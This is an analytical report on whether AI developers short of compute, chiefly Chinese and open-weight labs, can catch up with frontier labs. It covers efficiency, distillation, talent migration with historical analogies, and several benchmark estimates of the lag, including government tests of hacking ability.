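Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that followers short of computing power, or compute, probably can't catch up with the leaders. He noted that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Developers of open-weight models are similarly short of compute, partly because many of them are the same Chinese companies.

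A follower with less compute can try to make up for it by using what it has more efficiently. Ho argues that a better method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If the leader starts with ten times as much effective compute and both become twice as efficient, it still has ten times as much.

The follower might invent better methods of its own, because scarcity encourages it to economise and a leader may hesitate to risk an enormous training run on an untested idea. But testing ideas also takes compute, and experiments account for most of AI companies' compute spending. Some inventions also help large training runs more than small ones. Leaders can pay researchers more, too. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. Many of the most important advances, including reasoning models,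 came from companies with plenty of compute.

Copying the leader's methods saves research, but the follower still has to train a new model. If training takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests copying has not spared them most of the research. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models.

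Unlike the other two methods, distillation mostly helps the follower, but it probably reduces the computing power needed only severalfold, which is less than the tenfold disadvantage. Ho concludes that the three methods together probably can't make up the whole disadvantage, though he doesn't rule it out and calls his evidence limited.

He thinks the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and may widen. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, and they can use more of the best AI models to speed up their own research. He is less certain about the longer run, when China may catch up in chip making.

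### Why the measured gap stayed small

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. That is shorter than the lag of years that a tenfold disadvantage in compute might suggest.

Part of the answer is that a large ratio can amount to a short time. Suppose the leader's effective compute, which counts both more chips and better methods, grows *g*-fold each year. A follower that uses the same methods with *r* times less compute is then behind by

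lag in years = ln *r* ÷ ln *g*

If the leader's training compute quadruples and its methods become three times as efficient each year, *g* is 4 × 3 = 12. With half that yearly multiple, *g* is 6.

| Follower's disadvantage | Lag if *g* is 6 | Lag if *g* is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 6 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 15 months | 11 months |
| 30 times | 23 months | 16 months |

A tenfold compute disadvantage produces a lag of about a year. If distillation reduces the compute needed fourfold, the remaining disadvantage is 2.5 times and the lag is four to six months. The growth rates are illustrative, so the close match with the measured gap may be partly luck. Still, the calculation shows that Ho's argument is compatible with a small gap. It also explains why the gap could stay roughly constant as both sides' compute grew, because the lag depends on the ratio between them.

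Epoch AI's figures for individual models show how much efficiency varies. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Date | Operations used in training | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
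| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored far above GPT-4 with a fifth of the training compute, because methods had improved in the two years between them. It also scored about the same as xAI's Grok 3, which used almost 90 times as much compute. Ho considers the Grok models inefficient for their size, so GPT-5 is a fairer comparison. GPT-5 used about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored five points higher. These figures leave out the experiments before training, where the leaders' extra compute may matter more.

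A second explanation is that Chinese developers obtained compute despite the controls. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis for R1, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. Smuggling and renting added to the supply. This helps explain why the followers' compute disadvantage was about tenfold and not much larger, but it can't explain how they stayed close despite it.

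The tests may also overstate how capable followers' models are, as the supercomputer ranking overstated TaihuLight's performance. A developer with little compute can concentrate on the skills that well-known benchmarks measure. Kimi K3, which has good general scores but weak results at turning browser flaws into attacks, fits this pattern. The true lag in some abilities is probably longer than the index suggests, but if the bias stayed constant, the index would still show a gap that was growing quickly.

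Finally, the controls may take years to have their full effect, because chips keep working for several years and Chinese companies bought large numbers before each new restriction. In the calculation above, a compute disadvantage that grew from tenfold to thirtyfold would add five to seven months to the lag. Ho sees signs that the compute gap is starting to widen. The shortage that made Moonshot turn away new subscribers in July 2026 suggests that a lack of chips may limit how many people a follower can serve before it limits how good its best model is. But the United States began allowing H200 sales before the earlier restrictions had taken full effect, so a steady lag from now on would not prove that strict controls add nothing to it.

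## Skilled people who move

Governments can withhold chips from a follower, but they have less control over the people who know how to use those chips. A follower that hires someone from a leading organisation acquires some of that organisation's tacit knowledge. The historical cases suggest that this can save years, mostly when the follower already has the money, equipment and staff to use what the new hire knows.

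### Why written instructions are not enough

In a 1974 study, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser. Canadian researchers had already published the design, but no laboratory got a laser working from publications alone. Every successful team had been in personal contact with people who had built one, and advice from someone who had only read about the laser did not help.

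An experienced builder also remembers what failed and can answer questions that no author thought to cover. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union held the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe, who helped develop a centrifuge for enriching uranium. It released him in 1956 without his notes. Between 1958 and 1960 he rebuilt the machine from memory at the University of Virginia, and West European engineers later developed his design further.

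### Weapons and chips

The table gives the time from each arrival to a related success by the host.

| Newcomers | Host | Arrival | Host's success | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrico Fermi | US | January 1939 | First nuclear reactor, December 1942 | 3.9 |
| Wernher von Braun's team | US | September 1945 | First flight of the Redstone missile, August 1953 | 7.9 |
| Helmut Gröttrup's team | USSR | October 1946 | Flight of a V-2 copy, October 1948 | 2.0 |
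| Qian Xuesen | China | October 1955 | Flight of the DF-2 missile, June 1964 | 8.7 |
| A. Q. Khan | Pakistan | December 1975 | First enriched uranium, April 1978 | 2.3 |
| Liang Mong-song | Samsung | July 2011 | 14 nm chips in volume, February 2015 | 3.6 |
| Liang Mong-song | SMIC | October 2017 | 7 nm chip, by July 2021 | 3.8 |

The median interval is 3.8 years. Nobody knows how long each host would have taken without the newcomers, so these intervals don't measure how much time the newcomers saved.

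Fermi, who left Italy because its racial laws threatened his Jewish wife, had done the leading experiments on slow neutrons. Hans Bethe, whom a German university had dismissed in 1933, ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos. NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014) notes that several émigrés formed the core of the Manhattan Project. But the United States already had strong physicists of its own, including the Berkeley group that discovered plutonium. It also had companies able to build enormous factories.

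Two other refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, may have saved the project more time while working in Britain. In March 1940 they calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, when many physicists had assumed it would need tons of uranium. Their figure was too low. A British committee followed up their work and sent its findings to Washington, where the chairman of the American uranium committee locked them in his safe. The physicist Mark Oliphant discovered this when he visited in August 1941 and persuaded leading American scientists to act. Historians have no agreed estimate of the time saved.

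After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union divided the German rocket engineers. The Americans took von Braun, more than 100 of his colleagues and parts for about 100 V-2 missiles. The Soviet Union took about 150 rocket specialists, few of them from the top rank. It kept them on an island in a lake, apart from its own designers, and sent most of them home by the end of 1953. Even so, the Soviet Union was the first to fly an intercontinental missile and to launch a satellite.

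The Soviet Union had able designers, such as Sergei Korolev, and gave long-range missiles a higher priority. Its engineers had also worked beside Germans in German factories from the summer of 1945. A little over three years later they flew their copy of the V-2, which Germany had taken about six years to develop. Captured missiles, drawings and people all helped shorten the work, and nobody can separate their effects. American Major General Hugh Knerr warned in 1945 that his country would remain several years behind without the German scientists, but he was arguing for recruiting them.

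Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the US Air Force on its future research. In 1950 the US government accused him of being a communist and withdrew his security clearance. It then kept him in the country until 1955, partly so that his knowledge of military secrets would go out of date, and expelled him to China.

China had aircraft factories but almost no missile specialists, and Qian became the first head of its missile research academy. His return probably brought forward the country's missiles and atomic bomb by less than twenty years, though people in China often claim it was at least that. The Soviet Union supplied complete R-2 missiles, drawings and engineers until 1960, and many other Chinese scientists had also trained abroad. Yu Min, the leading designer of China's hydrogen bomb, had trained entirely in China.

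Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the European uranium-enrichment company, from 1972. In December 1975 he left for Pakistan with centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers, and in 1976 he took over a small enrichment project that Pakistan had already started. There is no reliable estimate of the time he saved, and Kemp's finding that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge suggests caution about crediting him with too much. But Iran, which bought designs from Khan's network in 1987, took about 12 years to test a centrifuge with uranium gas, while Pakistan took 28 months to produce its first enriched uranium. Iran was also at war in 1987 and had less urgent plans, so Khan's presence in Pakistan explains only part of the difference.

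Liang, a former senior research director at TSMC, joined Samsung in 2011. Samsung already had huge factories and its own research on the new transistor shape that 14 nm chips required. It began producing 14 nm chips in volume some months before TSMC had a comparable process. TSMC sued Liang, and in August 2015, when Samsung was already selling the chips, Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of the year.

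SMIC had recruited from TSMC since its founding in 2000, and in 2005 it agreed to pay $175 million to settle a lawsuit over trade secrets. It was struggling to make 28 nm chips well when Liang arrived. In December 2020 he submitted a resignation letter, though he ended up staying. He wrote in it that his team of more than 2,000 engineers had developed five generations of technology in about three years, and that other companies would need more than ten. That implies a saving of at least seven years. However, Liang was in a dispute with SMIC's board at the time and had reason to stress his own importance. He was also counting only development, not large-scale production.

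Hiring has not yet overcome China's shortage of EUV machines. According to the Reuters report of December 2025, former ASML engineers built the Chinese prototype, which had not yet made a working chip. Some of them worked under false names, and recruits received signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000.

### The best measurement of what migrants add

Individual cases don't show what would have happened without the newcomer. To address this, *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention*, by Moser, Voena and Waldinger, compares changes in American patenting in the research fields of German chemists who moved to the United States with changes in the fields of other German chemists. Chemists suit such a study because patents record their inventions unusually well. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields and, according to NBER, remained high into the 1950s.

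The émigrés might have gone into fields that were about to grow in America anyway. Moser and her co-authors therefore also used the pre-1933 fields of chemists dismissed by the Nazis to predict which American fields received émigrés. The dismissals were based on ancestry and politics rather than the prospects of American chemistry, so these predictions do not reflect American demand. They also found a substantial increase this way.

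A field that produces 31 per cent more inventions a year needs a little over nine months to produce what used to take a year. If patents are treated as a measure of research, this saves about a quarter of the time, within the range of a fifth to a third estimated for the Soviet atomic spies. The increase came mainly from new researchers whom the émigrés attracted to their fields, not from established inventors becoming more productive. New researchers take years to train, so a follower hoping to close a gap of months gets little benefit from them in time.

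### Where leading AI researchers train and work

Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, a think tank, traced the careers of more than 10,000 researchers who had papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the most selective in AI. Stan (2026) reports the results in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*.

| Share of leading researchers | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
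| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the US | 46% | 34% |
| With a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |

Researchers with Chinese first degrees are also staying in China more often. The share working there rose from 57 per cent in 2022 to 69 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Since 69 per cent of 57 is 39, people with Chinese first degrees account for nearly all of the 41 per cent who work in China. Few foreigners move there. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one had moved the other way.

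Most leading Chinese AI researchers established in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, looked up 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still there, 10 had gone to Chinese institutions and 3 were elsewhere. China's growing share of leading researchers therefore comes mainly from people who never left China.

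The few who returned have had a large influence. Yang Zhilin finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, turned down American employers and went home, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). He founded Moonshot in 2023. He had left the US before GPT-3 existed, so he brought research skill rather than a leading lab's latest methods. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent made its chief AI scientist, came directly from OpenAI, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. He is more likely than Yang to have brought knowledge of how a current frontier model is made.

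DeepSeek depends less on returnees. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution examined the 356 people credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers, up to V4 in April 2026. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145, or 53.5 per cent, had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The share among all 356 could be anywhere from 41 to 65 per cent, depending on the other 85. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers were in this China-only group, so foreign experience may matter more in the core team than among the staff as a whole.

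The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* describes competition between AI models as essentially a competition for talent. If so, the shift of talent towards China should have narrowed the gap between the two countries' models, but Epoch AI's average gap of seven months since 2023 shows no such effect so far. One reason may be that conference papers are a poor measure of frontier work, since the leading companies publish little of it. Google was the top workplace in the 2022 study, while Peking University and Tsinghua University came first and second in 2025. Another possible reason is China's shortage of computing power.

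### Pay and restrictions

Epoch AI puts a junior research scientist's pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The largest pay packages in China now reach 20 million yuan ($2.78 million), according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Meta had offered one young researcher about $250 million over four years, more than 20 times as much per year, though the offer was exceptional even in America.

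Much of the movement is within China. In one year, nearly 70 specialists left the team that builds ByteDance's main models, and about 30 of them joined Tencent. People who move this way can bring methods from a company that keeps its weights private to one that publishes them.

The United States and China have both made it harder for skilled people to cross their borders. In September 2025 the United States imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners, and it has since proposed a permanent fee of $103,265. By May 2026 China was requiring leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Rules in force since 15 September also let China stop citizens from leaving if they endanger its "industrial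 or technological security" (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

Later that month, Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children needed approval too. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), Bloomberg thought the policy could force ambitious specialists to choose early in their careers between staying and leaving. It could also discourage Chinese researchers in America from returning, since they might not be able to leave again. American visa barriers, by contrast, keep new graduates in China.

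Companies impose their own delays. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had barred some British staff from joining competitors for six months to a year after they left. In a field where followers are only months behind, much of what those people knew would be out of date or public by the time they started their new jobs.

### Do richer companies gain more?

In his argument about computing power, Ho also doubts that the movement of staff helps followers much overall. Some researchers leave OpenAI for companies with less computing power, such as Mistral, but others move in the opposite direction, especially from universities to rich companies. The leaders are also clustered around San Francisco, so know-how can spread more easily among them than to companies elsewhere. Ho cites one estimate that when other firms in a field raise their research spending by 10 per cent,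 a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent. He considers this effect too small to offset the leaders' extra computing power.

The pay figures and the 87 researchers who stayed support his view of where talented people prefer to work. But counting moves in each direction understates what followers gain. Suppose the leader has 90 useful ideas that the follower lacks, the follower has 9 that the leader lacks, and each recruit knows a third of their former employer's ideas. A recruit from the leader brings the follower 30 ideas, while a recruit from the follower brings the leader 3. If the follower publishes its methods, as many open-weight developers do, the leader can learn those 3 without hiring anyone.

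A small flow of people can therefore keep a follower from falling far behind in methods, even if richer companies hire most of the people both want. But it cannot supply the computing power needed to use those methods at full scale. Samsung and SMIC gained from Liang because they had factories and thousands of engineers for him to direct. An AI researcher who joins a company short of chips may have to wait to test what they know.

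## The measured gap between frontier and open-weight models

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. Later estimates are mostly shorter but still range from about two to ten months. The table lists the main estimates.

| Published | Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
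| May 2026 | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| May 2026 | US government tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| Spring 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Spring 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| June 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, for GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | British government tests of hacking skills | 4–7 months |
| August 2026 | Four benchmarks of long practical tasks | 4.8–6 months |
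| September 2026 | Questions about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | ECI for cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index, for Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 months at release, 3.1 on 3 December |

### General ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2023 at three months, or about 7 ECI points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found an average gap of four months, or 8 points, with a 90 per cent range of 7 to 11 points.

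The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap grew, because a change in the matching rule would have had a larger effect. Epoch's stricter rule would have raised the four-month estimate to six. Six months also fits the 8-point gap better, since 8 points is almost seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

Another set of estimates uses scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its Intelligence Index compares new releases, using tests that change between versions of the index. Its Progress Index, launched in October 2026, keeps a common scale for comparisons over several years.

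yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the Intelligence Index as it stood in June. Of 324 open models, 23 had beaten every open model before them. For each of the 23, the analyst found the earliest closed model with at least the same score. The lags ran from 2.2 months to 9.8 months, and GLM-5.2, then the best open model, was 3.4 months behind. The longest lag, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, may be inflated. The index consists of tests hard enough for 2026 models, and the oldest models score so low on them that their order is partly chance.

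Raschka applied the same method to the Progress Index, counting from the day each model's weights became public.

| Model | Weights published | Days behind on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag shows no clear trend across these five releases, which span almost two and a half years. Each figure comes from the day of a release, when the lag is at its shortest.

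### October to December 2026

Chinese developers publish most of the leading open-weight models. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, points out that from late July these developers released only fast, cheap "Flash" models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all launched new flagships. Some observers concluded that the American companies' new defences against distillation had stopped Chinese progress.

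Moonshot AI then launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, the stage in which a developer improves an existing model, largely through reinforcement learning. Moonshot therefore did not need to train a new model from scratch. The company reported that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computer tasks, compared with 66.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

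On launch day, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis had given Moonshot's model 55 points on its Intelligence Index, 3 below Opus 5.5 but 2 above GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1. According to 佘, Artificial Analysis expected the gap between the best open and closed models to fall from 12 points to 3 once Moonshot published the weights.

EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the gap back at 11 or 12 points by early December. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's score had fallen from 55 to 46 or 47, presumably after Artificial Analysis changed the tests. But the leaders had also improved. Fable 5.1 scored 166 on the ECI in October (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), and its successor, Fable 5.2, reached a record 174 by 11 November (Bogaart,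 Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Anthropic's Fable models had gained 8 points in little more than two months, equal to the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026.

Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on the Progress Index grew only from 64 days to 93 between 4 November and 3 December. When a leader jumps ahead, the capability gap in points widens at once, but the backward lag can grow by at most one day per day. Anyone who watches only the lag could therefore miss a large change at the frontier for some time.

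### One model, five different lags

DeepSeek released V4 Pro with open weights on 24 April 2026. Estimates of how far it trails the frontier range from two months to more than eight months, depending on the tester.

| Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
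| Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Attack on a simulated network | none, as it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | at least 7 months |
| US government tests in five fields | GPT-5 | about 8 months |

The eight-month figure comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, software engineering, abstract reasoning and hacking. Like Epoch, it estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, but it fitted its statistical model to individual questions and assumed that scores rise equally steeply with ability on every question. It drew the long-run trend from 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

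CAISI measures ability on an Elo scale, borrowed from chess, on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, give or take 28, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 13, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

The size of the gap varied greatly by subject:

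| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract visual puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

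V4 Pro came close to the frontier on familiar public tests but fell far behind on PortBench, whose questions CAISI keeps private, and on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, whose creators do the same. The mathematics tests are also a poor measure of the gap, because all the leading models score near 100 per cent.

There are several reasons to treat the eight-month estimate with caution. CAISI weighted the five fields equally and tested abstract reasoning and hacking with one benchmark each, so two benchmarks on which V4 Pro did badly carried two-fifths of the weight. It estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks. It also limited how much text each model could process per task, and it acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably in part for this reason. Outsiders cannot rerun the private tests. CAISI is also part of the Department of Commerce,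 which administers the export controls on AI chips, so its findings bear on its own department's policies.

CAISI committed to the full set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worst, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to publish. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA result to check that it was running the model properly. The eight-month gap is probably a fair estimate for unfamiliar and difficult tasks, but too long for the mathematics and science questions on which V4 Pro nearly matched the leaders.

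### Public and private tests

A comparison of 17 benchmarks in spring 2026 found the same pattern across many models. For each benchmark, the researchers set a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and recorded when a closed model and an open model first reached each one. This produced about 110 lags. Open models were recently 4 to 6 months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight with private questions.

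Public benchmark questions can get into a model's training data, which testers call contamination. The model may then remember an answer instead of working it out. A developer can also tune a model to a benchmark without seeing the questions, by training it on many tasks of the same type. Both raise scores for closed and open developers, so they shrink the measured gap only if open developers rely on them more. The difference between results on public and private benchmarks suggests that open developers do rely on them more.

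In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 in this way, because the model scored very high on well-known tests but seemed brittle elsewhere. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but some users with no such stake have had a similar experience. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own benchmarks, yet they still preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to the software Anthropic has built around its models, which benchmarks of the model alone don't measure.

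The private tests also have faults, several of which make the gap look too wide. To keep questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models on third-party servers, and a badly configured server can lower a model's scores. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to reach a given score early by luck. OpenAI had access to questions from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and developers of closed models may have seen some ARC puzzles when testers sent them through the companies' services.

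The researchers speculated that the gap in real work was larger than 8 to 10 months. Developers of every kind train on tasks that a computer can mark, and benchmark designers favour the same tasks. Large closed developers also have more business customers and learn from their problems. No study has yet measured the lag on ordinary paid work.

Epoch AI has measured the gap on at least one unusual skill, by asking models about 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. The test is small, but few developers are likely to have trained for it. The result falls between the public and private figures.

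### Matching rules and unreleased models

Estimates also disagree because analysts match models differently. The choice of method alone moved Kimi K2.6's estimated lag from 5.0 months to as much as 7.6. This matters less now that releases are more frequent, because an analyst who waits for an actual release cannot misdate frontier progress by much. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading developers, have together released a model every 51 days on average since 2025, compared with every 213 days up to mid-2024.

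Unreleased models are a larger source of uncertainty. Every estimate in the first table starts from the day a closed model reached users, although its developer may have had it for months. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They assume Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the public could use Fable 5, a model of the same class. If a similar delay applied to Fable 5.1, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had a 93-day lag in December, would have trailed Anthropic's internal models by about 207 days, or nearly seven months.

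People preparing defenses against misuse can still measure the lag from the leader's public release. Someone estimating how quickly followers can reproduce a leader's work should measure it from the end of the leader's training, if the leader discloses that date.

### Hacking skills

The gap in hacking ability matters more for safety than the gap in general ability, and estimates of it tend to be longer. The fullest account is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

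AISI also told the models to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI regards this as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has few such networks. The result also doesn't show whether a model stalled because it couldn't carry out a particular attack or because it lost track of a long plan.

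AISI concluded from these tests that the gap was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The evidence for this narrowing comes from two new models and from earlier internal tests that AISI has not published in detail. It also doesn't show that open-weight models can keep up with the latest advances. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before those jumps. CAISI likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight hacking model when it was released but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

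In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the ECI built for cybersecurity and put GLM-5.3's lag at the upper end of AISI's range. Part of the difference from AISI's estimate may come from the date of measurement. Mantell and Stewart describe the result as a comparison with the top closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Cloutier and colleagues discussed GLM-5.3 on 21 August, so it had been available for at least eight weeks by the time of Barry's estimate. If Barry counted back from October, the model was no more than about five months behind when it came out, which agrees with AISI.

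AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results, except for the 76 per cent, which The Decoder reported:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at turning browser flaws into attacks | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws (of 41) that gave the model full control | not given | 0 | 20 on average |
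| Steps completed (of 32) on the simulated network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network in 10 attempts | not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

These scores show that a model can be substantially better than its open rivals and still be far below the closed frontier, but they can't be reliably converted into a lag in months. The institutes could run only a few tests on Moonshot's servers, and Kimi K3's overall hacking score has a wide range of uncertainty because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The simulated network also had no defenders or security software, so completing the attack does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

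### A steady lag or repeated cycles?

The studies differ on whether the gap is growing. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found that it had narrowed from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed too. But a comparison of 17 benchmarks showed that the gap was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has grown since then on both public and private tests. Epoch's two averages are too close together to show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

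On one reading, open-weight models stay a fairly constant distance behind the frontier. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, describes open models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable kinds of work possible. He was surprised that the closed models' lead did not grow from mid-2025, given how much more computing power their developers had. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), he suggests that closed developers could still widen their lead by training their models directly on user feedback, which a developer that only publishes weights can't easily collect.

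Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap widens and narrows in cycles. A leading company discovers a new way to improve models and jumps ahead. Other developers work out what it did, partly by studying its products, and close the gap until the next discovery. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three periods and use different benchmarks for each, because old benchmarks can't distinguish between new models and new benchmarks are too hard for old models.

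| Period | Closed model that set the standard | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | almost 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | Updated DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5 months |
| Long practical tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Long practical tasks | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

The first interval runs from March 2023, when developers could first use GPT-3.5 Turbo. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves in each period. That fairly describes the first change, but the second was a fall of between 29 and 44 per cent. Three periods are also very few, and an analyst who picks the starting model and benchmarks afterwards has considerable freedom to influence the result. The frontier models' head starts also differed. On the paper's composite scores, which set each period's best model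 at 100, Llama 2 was 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, while DeepSeek-R1 was only 12.1 points behind o1.

Followers may be catching up faster partly because AI progress in general has sped up. The frontier's pace on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, which by itself could halve the time a follower needs to catch up. But the pace had changed little by the third period, so something else must explain the later fall in catch-up time. Distillation may be one cause, since developers can learn more from a model that writes out long solutions than from one that gives brief answers.

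Matching the model that opened a period is also easier than matching the current frontier. By the time the updated R1 matched o1-preview in May 2025, OpenAI had released o3 and Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro. A follower can take less time to match each successive model without ever overtaking the leader.

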